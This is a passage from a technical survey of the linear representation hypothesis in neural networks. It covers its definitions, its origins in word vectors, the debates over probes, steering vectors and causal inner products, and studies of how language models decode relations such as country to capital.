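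The documents are consistent with the idea having more than one source. Word vectors gave the hypothesis its best-known example and the picture of adding and subtracting concepts, and several of the papers that helped extend the idea to hidden layers cite work on them. But the claim that directions are the basic units of deep networks grew mainly out of research on neurons in vision models. Olah and colleagues could have made most of their 2020 argument without the king and queen result.

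Cammarata, who helped make that argument, now criticizes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the team misread its main example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to be spread across dog neurons, because nothing later in the network uses that combination. In a version of InceptionV1 retrained with a better architecture but the same size and training data, nearly all neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas the team had previously found almost none. This doesn't refute linear representation, since single neurons are directions too, but it weakens one of the original reasons for looking beyond neurons.

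The phrase itself spread quickly. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 for papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis".

| Year | New papers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 149 |
| 2025 | 447 |

Lee and colleagues also found three earlier papers that used "linear representation hypothesis" in unrelated senses. A 1976 cognitive science paper used it for the idea that people picture numbers along a line, and a 2001 paper on animal cognition used it for the ordering of stimuli. A 2007 paper referred to a "non-linear representation hypothesis" when discussing classification problems. They credit *Toy Models of Superposition* with the growth after 2022, although the largest proportional jump came two years after it appeared. When they sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis, they listed nearly 40 that assume it to justify a method and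 17 that report examples for or against it.

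## What the hypothesis claims and what it predicts

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims. These differ in whether they cover every feature in a network or only a few, and in whether they concern reading a concept from an activation or changing that concept. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

### The definition of 2022

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature has a direction W and, for a given input, a strength x, and the activation is the sum

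activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Suppose the direction for French text is (1, 0) and the direction for questions is (0.6, 0.8). If a text is French with strength 2 and a question with strength 1, its activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Only this last step, scaling and adding the directions, has to be linear. The model can use any amount of non-linear computation to determine from the words whether a text is French.

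The definition depends on what counts as a feature, and Elhage and colleagues found no answer that satisfied them. If any function of the input counts, so does "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of two features. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out anything a network has learned that we don't yet understand. They used a definition of a feature in terms of neurons, but said they weren't very attached to it. They also said that one can see a non-linear representation as a linear one "with more exotic features". This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when a feature doesn't fit, we may just have chosen the wrong feature.

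"Toy Models of Superposition" gives three reasons to expect linear representations. A neuron that compares its input with a template naturally gives a larger output for a better match. The next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. What a network learns about one direction can also carry over to new combinations of features.

The second reason conflates two properties that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that the activation is the sum given above. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength, up to a small error. In the example, the activation's dot product with the French direction is 2.6, which is too high because the question direction partly overlaps with the French direction.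 The probe (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the question direction, gives the correct strength, 2. The best vector for reading a feature can therefore differ from the vector that the network adds to represent it.

Sometimes no such probe exists. Put three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and let only one be present at a time. A non-linear rule can identify the feature by choosing the nearest direction. But the three directions add up to zero, so any probe's readings for them do too, and they can't be 1, 0 and 0. (Adding a constant to the readings doesn't help, since the probe would then detect the feature when none is present.)

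Garg and colleagues calculated how many more dimensions the second property requires. If at most k of m possible features are present at once, a non-linear method can recover them from a number of dimensions that grows like k log(m/k). With linear probes, the number has to grow almost as fast as k² log m, so doubling the number of features present roughly quadruples the dimensions required. A network could fit the 2022 formula and still contain features that linear probes can't read.

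### Dropping the single direction

By July 2024, Chris Olah thought the 2022 definition had mixed up the idea that every feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In an update for Anthropic, he kept only the second, which has two parts. *Composition as addition* means the network represents several features together by adding their vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means it represents more of a feature by making the feature's vector longer.

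Under the 2024 definition, a feature can take up several dimensions. Suppose a network places the days of the week around a circle, so that each day has its own ray from the centre. Moving an activation outward along Tuesday's ray makes it represent Tuesday more strongly, while rotating it to Wednesday's ray changes the day. This circle doesn't fit the 2022 definition, because no single direction represents the day of the week. The 2024 definition accepts it, but would still rule out an arrangement in which a short vector stood for Monday and a longer one in the same direction stood for Tuesday, because scaling would then change the day instead of how strongly it is represented.

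Olah argued that most research methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling failed. That is a reasonable way to decide which part of a theory matters most. But he changed the definition after Joshua Engels and colleagues had reported multidimensional features, so those features can't count as a successful prediction of the new definition.

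Another proposal, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), combines directions into regions. It defines the concept *bird*, for example, as the region where the readings for several attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs, all exceed a threshold.

### All features or some

According to Lee and colleagues, Lewis Smith distinguished two versions of the hypothesis in 2024. In the strong version, networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, while in the weak version they represent some features this way.

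One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and Lee and colleagues think researchers have already found several. A single good example establishes the weak version, and no counterexample can refute it, because it claims only that some features are linear. It also gives no reason to expect another feature, or the same feature in another model, to be linear. Yet Lee and colleagues find that most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on something like the weak version.

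### Reading a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes three senses in which earlier work treated a single concept as linear. In the *subspace* sense, the offsets for all pairs such as *king* and *queen* lie along one line. In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can read the concept off an activation. In the *intervention* sense, adding a steering vector changes the concept without changing others.

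They connected the three senses at the very end of a language model, where a word's probability depends on the dot product of the final vector, h, with the word's unembedding vector, u. The total in the softmax cancels when we compare two words:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

The left side is called the log-odds of *queen* over *king*. If the offsets from male to female words all point in the same direction, a dot product with that direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a scale factor that can vary between pairs. The subspace sense therefore implies the measurement sense.

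Intervention is harder, because the steering vector must not disturb other concepts. Suppose the unembedding offset from male to female is (1, 0) and the offset from English to French is (1, 1). The words *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* could then be at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). If the final vector is (−2, 1), the log-odds are −2 for *queen* over *king* and −1 for *roi* over *king*. Adding the gender offset (1, 0) raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* to −1, but it also raises those of *roi* over *king* to 0, making French more likely. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* to −1 and leaves those of *roi* over *king* unchanged, because (1, −1) is at right angles to the French offset. The vector for reading gender is therefore (1, 0), while the vector for changing only gender is (1, −1).

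Training depends only on the dot products between final vectors and unembedding vectors, so it doesn't fix the ordinary angle between the two offsets. If we stretch all the unembedding vectors along one axis and shrink the final vectors along that axis to match, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but the angles between concepts change.

Park and colleagues therefore introduced a *causal inner product*, a replacement for the dot product under which the vectors for any two causally separable concepts are at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender is separable from the choice between English and French, since there is a word for each of the four combinations, but the choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian.

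In the example, one causal inner product of (a, b) and (c, d) is ac − ad − bc + 2bd, which is 0 for the two offsets. Its matrix M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender offset by M gives (1, −1), which changes only gender, and multiplying the French offset by M gives (0, 1), which changes only the language. The causal inner product thus converts a direction for reading a concept into a direction for changing it, which connects all three senses.

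Nobody can list all the separable concepts in a real model, so Park and colleagues estimated M from the vocabulary. They assumed that knowing a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about whether it is male or female. The covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors describes how their coordinates vary together, and the assumption led Park and colleagues to use its inverse as their estimate. For a vocabulary of only the four words above, the estimate is 4M, which differs from M only in scale. Their assumption allows many other inner products, and they acknowledged having no principle for choosing among them.

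### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. They took 22 concepts from BATS and added four pairs of languages and the contrast between common and rare words. For each concept, they averaged all the unembedding offsets except one, then measured how far the remaining offset extended along the average. For 26 concepts, the offsets of true pairs extended much further than those between randomly chosen words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, on which GloVe had also done badly.

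This comparison is easier to pass than the shuffling test Fournier and colleagues had used on word vectors, and it doesn't rule out that the offsets agree only because the words fall into classes such as countries and capitals.

The average offset from French to Spanish words also worked as a probe on text, separating French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. In the intervention test, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was initially *king*. As Park and colleagues added more of the gender steering vector, *Queen* and then *queen* became the most likely next word, and *king* dropped out of the top five. The vector raised the log-odds of *queen* over *king* but did not change those of *King* over *king*, so it didn't affect capitalisation.

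*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applied the causal inner product to 28 pairs of languages in three multilingual models and found that the directions were stable and largely separable.

Park and colleagues changed the vector just before the unembedding, where adding any fixed vector changes every log-odds in proportion to the amount added, so the steering result is less surprising than it looks. The experiment tested whether the direction from one set of word pairs affected the right words without affecting others. They didn't study the intermediate layers, where most work on probes and steering is done.

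### Right angles in high dimensions

Park and colleagues also reported that the vectors for most of their concepts were nearly at right angles to each other under the estimated causal inner product. In a later paper on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they found right angles in hierarchies of concepts too. For instance, the vector for *animal* was at right angles to the difference between the vectors for *mammal* and *animal*.

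In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) ran the code from the later paper on other words. Joy and sadness also came out at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of about a hundred random words each did too. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's vectors, which have 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.02, or little more than one degree from a right angle.

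Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, extended the objection to the LLaMA-2 paper. Using the inverse covariance amounts to rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, which pushes word vectors towards right angles whatever the words mean. Even random, untrained unembeddings produced the same geometry. Golechha and colleagues also pointed out that *king* and *queen* differ in more than gender. The pair could equally illustrate a change from words starting with *k* to words starting with *q*, or from one playing card to the one below it.

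One of the Gemma paper's authors replied under Golechha and Nandi's post. When joy and sadness were estimated separately, the cosine between them was 0.22, so they were neither at right angles nor opposite. The reply also described new controls. In one, a random vector r replaced the vector for *animal*, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this trivial. If m is the vector for *mammal*, then (m − r) · r equals m · r minus the squared length of r. Since m · r is close to zero, the difference is almost certain to be negative.

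In another control, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words and estimated each category's vector from separate data. The right angles disappeared with the shuffled unembeddings but remained with the real ones.

Near-right angles are therefore weak evidence without a control like this one. The objection is weaker against the finding that true word pairs share a direction, because random offsets in a high-dimensional space would not share one.

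### Making the claim specific

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims linear representation should specify the model, layer, feature and data. The claim is then that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers, plus a constant, predicts the feature on those data within a stated error. Unlike the weak version, this claim can turn out to be false. It also covers features without an opposite, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, which don't fit Park and colleagues' word pairs.

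Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A network might store whether a text is French along a direction that no later layer uses. A probe would find the direction, but changing the activation along it would not affect the output. To show that the network uses the direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and check that the output changes accordingly.

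This precision makes the hypothesis less general. A finding about gender in the last layer of LLaMA-2 is no longer evidence about any other feature or layer, unless a further theory connects them. Much of the hypothesis's appeal was that it seemed to provide such a connection.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify versions of the hypothesis by which changes to a representation count as mere changes of description. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and adjust the network's weights to compensate, an offset of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). But a probe of (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. For example, the old probe gives 7 for the activation (3, 4), and the new probe gives 7 for the rescaled activation (6, 4). The offset and the probe had the same coordinates before the change, but they now point 37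 degrees apart.

Claims that offsets are equal, or that a probe can read a feature, remain true under any such stretching. Claims about angles remain true only if we stretch the space equally in all directions, and claims about lengths can fail even then. Yao and colleagues note that researchers often compare probes and steering vectors by their cosine without saying which measure of angle they assume. In this framework, Park and colleagues and their critics disagree about which inner product makes a right angle meaningful.

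Yao and colleagues' main example is a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse requests. The researchers added a vector to activations and, in a separate intervention, removed that vector's direction from activations. The vector's length mattered only when they added it. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about "the refusal direction".

### Five predictions

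A general hypothesis can still gain support if its consequences turn out to be true. The best support comes from a prediction that was made before anyone knew the result and that the result could have refuted. The five predictions below differ in how well they meet that standard.

1. **Relations act as fixed linear maps.** In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig proposed that every pair in a relation has the same offset. The more general form, which Lee and colleagues connect with work by Evan Hernandez and colleagues from 2024, is object = W × subject + b, with one matrix W and one vector b for the whole relation. The 2013 proposal is the special case in which W changes nothing. The general form can also handle months on a circle, since a single rotation takes each month to the next. A relation would count against the prediction if a model answered questions about it correctly but no map fitted to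 some of its pairs worked on the others. The 2022 definition doesn't imply this prediction, because a network could represent France and Paris linearly and still look up the capital in a non-linear way.

2. **Linear probes can read the features that a model uses.** Elhage and colleagues stated this in September 2022, when they called linear features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. It was not entirely new. According to Garg and colleagues, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had shown in 2016 that linear classifiers could extract features from vision models, and did so better in deeper layers. For features that nobody had yet probed, though, it was an advance prediction. To refute it, researchers would need a feature that a non-linear probe can read at some layer and a linear probe cannot, along with an intervention showing that the model uses the feature there.

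3. **Adding a direction adds its concept in proportion.** The 2022 formula implies this, Park and colleagues derived a version for the last layer in 2023, and Olah made it part of the definition in 2024. In Park and colleagues' version, the proportion applies to log-odds and not to probabilities. If each step adds 1.5 to log-odds that start at −2, the probability of *queen* relative to *king* goes from 12% to 38%, 73% and 92%. The prediction fails if larger additions stop strengthening the concept, reverse it or change unrelated concepts. Very large additions may break any network, so a fair test has to specify the range beforehand.

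4. **Sparse methods recover more directions than dimensions.** Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that finding features in superposition was "a relatively standard sparse coding" problem. The method looks for a large set of directions such that each activation is close to a sum of only a few of them. They expected this to be difficult in large models. Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to language models on any scale in 2023, so this is a clear advance prediction. The number of directions is no evidence in itself, because the user chooses it. The prediction fails if the directions change from one training run to the next, or if they describe the model's computation no better than arbitrary directions do.

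5. **Each feature is one direction.** This is the plain reading of the 2022 formula, which gives every feature its own W. It would be false if a model used a feature that takes up two or more dimensions and doesn't split into separate one-dimensional features. Elhage and colleagues did anticipate the problem and referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, but Olah acknowledged in 2024 that they had never published it.

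## Whether word vectors justified expectations about transformers

When Elhage and colleagues named the linear representation hypothesis in 2022, they put word embeddings first among the findings that motivated it. But they didn't spell out an argument leading from word vectors to transformers. Such an argument needs at least three premises:

1. Relations between words correspond to shared offsets between word vectors.
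2. Whatever produces those offsets is also at work in transformers.
3. It shapes the activations in every layer, and not just the fixed vectors for single words.

The first premise is only partly true, since offsets agree fairly well for inflections but hardly at all for synonyms. So even if the other two premises were certain, we could only expect transformers to represent some concepts roughly as directions. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, would need other support.

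### The shared last step

A transformer ends with the same dot product and softmax as skip-gram. So if the log-odds of *woman* over *man* matched those of *queen* over *king* in every context, the two unembedding offsets would have to be equal.

This condition is much harder to meet in a transformer. In skip-gram, the ratios only have to match for each neighbouring word, averaged over all the sentences that contain it. A transformer predicts the next word after each particular text, so the ratios would have to match for every text. After "He castled early to protect his", *king* is far more likely than *queen*, but *man* is no more likely than *woman*.

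The first word-vector offsets came from a non-linear network, and Mikolov and colleagues suggested in October 2013 that such networks might also tend to learn linear structure. But their evidence concerned fixed word vectors, not activations.

Karkada and colleagues provided better evidence for the second premise in 2026. They found that the loop of months they had derived for word vectors also appears inside large language models, as do the arrangements they predicted for historical years and US states. They also cite earlier findings that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex patterns, which may be why the arrangements still appear in much deeper networks.

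However, these arrangements are loops and curves. The result strengthens the link between word vectors and transformers but weakens the idea that both represent each concept as one direction. The proofs also cover only fixed word vectors. When a prompt makes clear that *May* is the month rather than the verb, the arrangement of the months in a transformer becomes increasingly circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of that process.

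### Sums in the residual stream

The design of transformers seems to be another reason to expect linear structure. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", because layers connect to it only through linear maps. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University website, disputes that we learn much from the residual stream being a sum of layer outputs. Adding a vector at one layer changes the outputs of all later layers non-linearly. Suppose the stream holds a single number x, and the next layer adds 3 × (x − 2) if x is above 2 and nothing otherwise. Starting from x = 1, adding 1 raises the result by 1, but adding 2 raises it by 5. The note also points out that we can write any network's current state as a sum of its layers' outputs,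 by giving the latest layer a weight of one and the earlier layers a weight of zero.

The note accepts that log-odds are linear in the vector at the last layer. It also accepts that adding vectors in earlier layers often works, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use information additively. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so whether it works has to be established by experiment.

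### Why linear formats are cheap

Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue for linear representation without relying on word vectors. They note that the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. The vast majority of a network's computation is linear, and each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights alone can select the feature.

A feature might be present when the reading x along some direction is near zero, and absent when x is a large positive or negative number. A single neuron of the usual kind can't detect such a feature, but three can if a second linear map combines their outputs as r(x + 1) − 2r(x) + r(x − 1), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. This expression equals 1 at x = 0, and 0 when x is at least 1 or at most −1.

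Three neurons and a linear map fit into one feedforward layer, which could then add its result to the residual stream as an ordinary direction. This would use a small fraction of the neurons in a model with dozens of layers and thousands of neurons in each. Elhage and colleagues conceded that networks can decode non-linear representations over several layers, but said their intuition was that this is generally inefficient. The most efficient format may also depend on the task. A circle could be more convenient than a line for working out which month comes five months after November.

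The argument therefore supports a tendency toward linear representations, with exceptions where a non-linear format is useful enough to justify the extra neurons. But unlike the derivations for word vectors, it applies to hidden layers.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) explicitly constructs transformers that represent grammatical categories in low-dimensional linear subspaces. This proves that such representations are possible, but how ordinary training would produce them remains an open question.

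### A theory of the last layer

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive linear structure from next-word prediction. They describe each word as a unique list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender. The probability of each next word depends only on the concepts the context has settled.

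The language model in this theory has one vector for each context and one for each word, and a softmax turns their dot products into probabilities. Training can adjust every vector freely, like an entry in a table. The theory leaves out the layers that a real transformer uses to compute a context's vector.

Linear structure can arise from matching log-odds. If gender is independent of all other concepts, the log-odds of the female word over the male word are the same for every pair, in every context that leaves gender open. The offsets from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman* can then differ only along directions that those contexts don't use, by the same argument as for skip-gram. Jiang and colleagues called it "stringent" to require matching log-odds in every context, because real concepts depend on one another.

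Their main contribution concerns gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the vectors in whatever way reduces the error fastest. Once a context has settled that the next word is female, *king* should have a probability of zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the dot products further apart. Let Δ be the offset from a male word to its female counterpart, and let w₁ and w₀ be the vectors for contexts that settle on female and male. This part of the error is

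e^(−Δ · w₁) + e^(Δ · w₀)

The error keeps shrinking as Δ gets longer. An earlier theorem about classifiers implies that Δ also turns towards the direction that separates w₁ from w₀ by the widest margin. All the word pairs share w₁ and w₀, so their offsets all turn towards the same direction.

For example, let w₁ be (1, 0) and w₀ be (0, −1), and let two offsets start at right angles, at (2, 0) and (0, 3). After 1,000 units of training time, they are about (6.92, 6.91) and (6.91, 6.93). If the context vectors are trained too, and all the vectors start at right angles to one another and equal in length, the offset between the two contexts also ends up parallel to the word offsets.

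The proofs cover a simplified part of the task, in which contexts determine only one concept. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part dominates the full task because probabilities near zero require the largest dot products. They tested this by simulating the full task with three to seven concepts that depended on one another at random. The average cosine was at least 0.97, both between word offsets for the same concept and between word offsets and context offsets. Matching log-odds can't fully explain this alignment, since the concepts weren't independent.

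Researchers also looked for the agreement between contexts and words in a real model, LLaMA-2. They took sentences from books in two languages and computed the average offset between the model's final vectors for the sentences in each language. They compared this with the average unembedding offsets for the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used. The offset between French and Spanish sentences was most similar to the one between French and Spanish words. Pairs of English sentences that differed in only one or two words gave similar results.

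The cosines were lower than in the simulations, and Jiang and colleagues used their absolute values, so an offset pointing in the opposite direction would also have counted as similar. Even so, the language result could have been different.

The assumption of yes-or-no concepts matters a lot. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) also treats the last layer's vectors as freely adjustable, but considers prompts such as "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" If moving the start day by one moves every answer by one day, the best vectors are arranged in a matching cycle. Next-word training can therefore produce lines or cycles at the last layer, depending on the data.

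### How offsets become parallel during training

Jiang and colleagues' offsets would become exactly parallel only if training continued forever. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out what happens during training in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network learns about objects that are square or round and red or blue. They measured the cosine between the circle-to-square offset for red objects and the same offset for blue ones. The lower this cosine is, the worse a linear probe trained to recognise the shapes of red objects will do on blue ones.

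The exact solution rests on strong assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer and no non-linear step.
- Training minimises squared error, without a softmax.
- The output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden layer.
- The data are symmetrical, so swapping squares with circles, or red with blue, leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged.

Under these assumptions, the two offsets differ only because of an interaction between shape and colour, which distinguishes red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds of object. If ν is the strength of this interaction relative to the strength of shape, the cosine between the offsets is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). After training, ν is the geometric mean of its value in the inputs and its value in the targets, which are the outputs the network learns to produce.

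Suppose ν is 0.5 in the inputs and 0.02 in the targets, which correspond to cosines of 0.33 and 0.96. The hidden layer ends up with ν = √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1, a cosine of 0.82. With six hidden layers, and assuming also that all layers grow in step, the cosine in the last hidden layer is 0.94. If the network starts from very small weights, the cosine rises close to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value.

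Yang and colleagues also studied very wide networks with one hidden layer and a non-linear step. They proved that, for two families of non-linear functions, this step never makes positively aligned offsets more parallel and usually makes them less parallel. They tested the idea on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google language model, using 18 pairs of languages with 80 word pairs each. When they removed the non-linear function from the feedforward layer just before the final activations, the offsets became more parallel for all 18 language pairs. Probes generalised at least as well for 17 of the pairs, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

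The predictions about depth and starting weights held in small image networks, even though those networks violated most of the assumptions. The main lesson for the argument from word vectors is that parallel offsets depend on the data. Clean labels for shape and colour make the targets nearly linear before training begins. The targets in next-word prediction are noisier, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so more depends on how regular the inputs are.

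### Clearest in the middle

Yang and colleagues' theory predicts that offsets become more parallel with each layer if the targets are more regular than the inputs. They found this in DINOv3, a vision model, but in language models the clearest linear structure often appears well before the final layer.

The proofs by Park, Jiang and their colleagues apply only to the vector just before the unembedding, but most experiments find that linear probes and steering vectors work best in middle layers. Lee and colleagues describe this as a gap between theory and experiment. In one 28-layer model, for instance, probes and steering vectors both worked best at layer 15 for six behaviours that included refusal and sycophancy. When researchers have found non-linear representations, it has most often been in the last layer.

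The best layer to probe also depends on the concept. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), truthfulness is easiest to read in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, while toxicity and sentiment become clear in later layers.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that use a text's vector to classify, group or rank it. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. They suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but still hold most of the useful information, whereas the last layer is specialised for the training task. Image transformers trained to predict the next piece of a picture also compressed information in their middle layers, which suggests that the training task matters more than the kind of data.

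*Where meaning lives* (2026) gives a similar explanation for properties of words that psychologists study. Linear probes rarely predict these properties best from the last layer, but the paper cautions that that layer may still contain the information in a form that is harder to read linearly.

Specialisation explains why the last layer might be worse for many purposes, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why the structure in the middle layers should be linear. The efficiency argument of 2022 could help explain this. A feature in a middle layer may be useful to many later layers, all of which start with a linear map, but only the unembedding uses the last layer. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing features by how many later layers use them.

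Part of the gap may also arise because the theories and experiments concern different things. The last-layer theories are about contrasts between possible next words, such as *king* and *queen*, while many experiments look for properties of the text so far, such as whether a statement is true. A model can be about to write *the* after either a true or a false statement, and those theories don't require the final vector to represent whether the statement was true linearly, or at all.

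### A reason to look, and a reason to expect

Word vectors were a good reason to look for linear structure in transformers. The two kinds of model had enough in common to make the idea plausible, and testing it with linear methods took little effort.

Word vectors were weak evidence that transformers would represent concepts as directions. At the last layer, the expectation was reasonable for contrasts that change word probabilities in a regular way, such as singular and plural, and Jiang and colleagues have since strengthened the case. For middle layers, nobody had derived such directions from word statistics in 2022, and nobody has yet done so for a realistic transformer. The efficiency argument was a better reason to expect directions there, and it doesn't depend on word-vector arithmetic.

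Word-vector offsets were consistent for some kinds of relation but not for others, so anyone who took word vectors as a guide to transformers should have expected a similar mixture. Many people expected more consistency than the measurements supported.

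## Relations between words inside language models

To complete "The capital of Poland is", a language model has to get from *Poland* to *Warsaw*. In 2013, researchers proposed that with word vectors, adding the same vector to any country's vector would give roughly the vector of its capital. Since 2023, several teams have looked for a similar operation inside transformers and found it for some relations, mostly in a modified form.

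### Adding a vector to get the capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied GPT2-Medium, a small 24-layer model. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. When they prompted the model for Poland's capital, *Poland* first became the top prediction. At layer 19, the feed-forward network added a vector that changed the top prediction to *Warsaw*.

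The researchers saved that vector and used it in unrelated text. They gave the model a meaningless repeating sequence with no hint about capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which leads it to predict *China*. When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the top prediction became *Beijing*.

Across all the countries, the right capital ranked first 21.3% of the time, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%. The capital vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, where the top word was usually still the country. Word-vector arithmetic fails in the same way when the search is allowed to return words from the question. The larger model GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did well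 at capitalising but less well at capitals and the past tense.

Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only in one-to-one relations, the same kind that suits word-vector offsets. The mechanism also seems specific to recalling facts from training. When the prompt already contained the answer, the model did almost as well with some of its later feed-forward networks switched off.

A vector can also specify a task without leading directly to the answer. Suppose a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and then a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that a small number of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, carry a compact representation of the task, which they called a *function vector*. Adding this vector in the middle layers makes the model perform the task on a prompt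 with no examples, or in ordinary prose. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) describes how to compute the vector for Llama 2 by averaging the output of each of 100 chosen heads over many prompts with eight examples, then adding the 100 averages.

A function vector differs from an offset between question and answer because the later layers still have to work out the answer. The same function vector could therefore take *hot* to *cold* and *cold* to *hot*. No offset v can do both, because adding it twice would lead back to *hot*, which means 2v = 0. Todd and colleagues also found that adding two function vectors sometimes triggers a more complex task that combines them. Their results are evidence that models represent tasks as directions, but they don't show how a model gets from *hot* to *cold*.

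### A linear map for each relation

When two subjects have the same answer, as two cities in the same state do, a fixed offset can't be exact for both, but a linear map can because it can discard the differences between the subjects. Suppose the first number in a musician's vector represents the instrument and the second represents the birthplace, and two trumpeters have the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −2). The map that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero sends both to (1, 0).

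Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore tried to approximate each relation by

o = Ws + b

Here, s is the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer. The fixed offset of 2013 is the case where W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The general form is called a *linear relational embedding*, after a scheme that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2000.

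The researchers took W from the model's derivative, called the Jacobian, which is a table of how fast each number in o changes with each number in s. The Jacobian gives the best linear approximation near one subject, but that approximation may be poor further away. For example, the function s² has slope 6 at s = 3, so its linear approximation there is 9 + 6(s − 3). At s = 3.1 this gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

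Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians for eight subjects and tested the resulting map on other subjects. They had to multiply W by a constant greater than 1 because the derivative underestimated how much o changes. They tested 47 relations with over 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J, and scored only the facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map predicted the same first token as the full model for most subjects. The fixed offset did worse on every type of relation.

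The linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The methods also did badly on other relations whose answers are people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible answers. These failures count against the prediction that relations act as fixed linear maps, though a map fitted to more than eight examples might have done better.

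Inverting the linear map W tests whether the model uses the relation that the map describes. Changing the output from o to a new answer o′ requires changing the subject's activation by about W⁻¹(o′ − o). Adding this change to the activation for *Miles Davis* can make the model predict that he plays the guitar. Edits were more successful for relations with more faithful maps, with a correlation of 0.84.

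The maps could also recover facts that the model didn't output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J will usually complete a third statement with *Oslo*. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top prediction was correct 2% of the time. A relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time.

### What the map adds to the offset

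Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on the newer model OLMo-3-7B. The map for capitals matched the model's output 87.5% of the time, and the map for a person's father matched it 7.5% of the time. They chose the layer and scaling constant using the same subjects they scored, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

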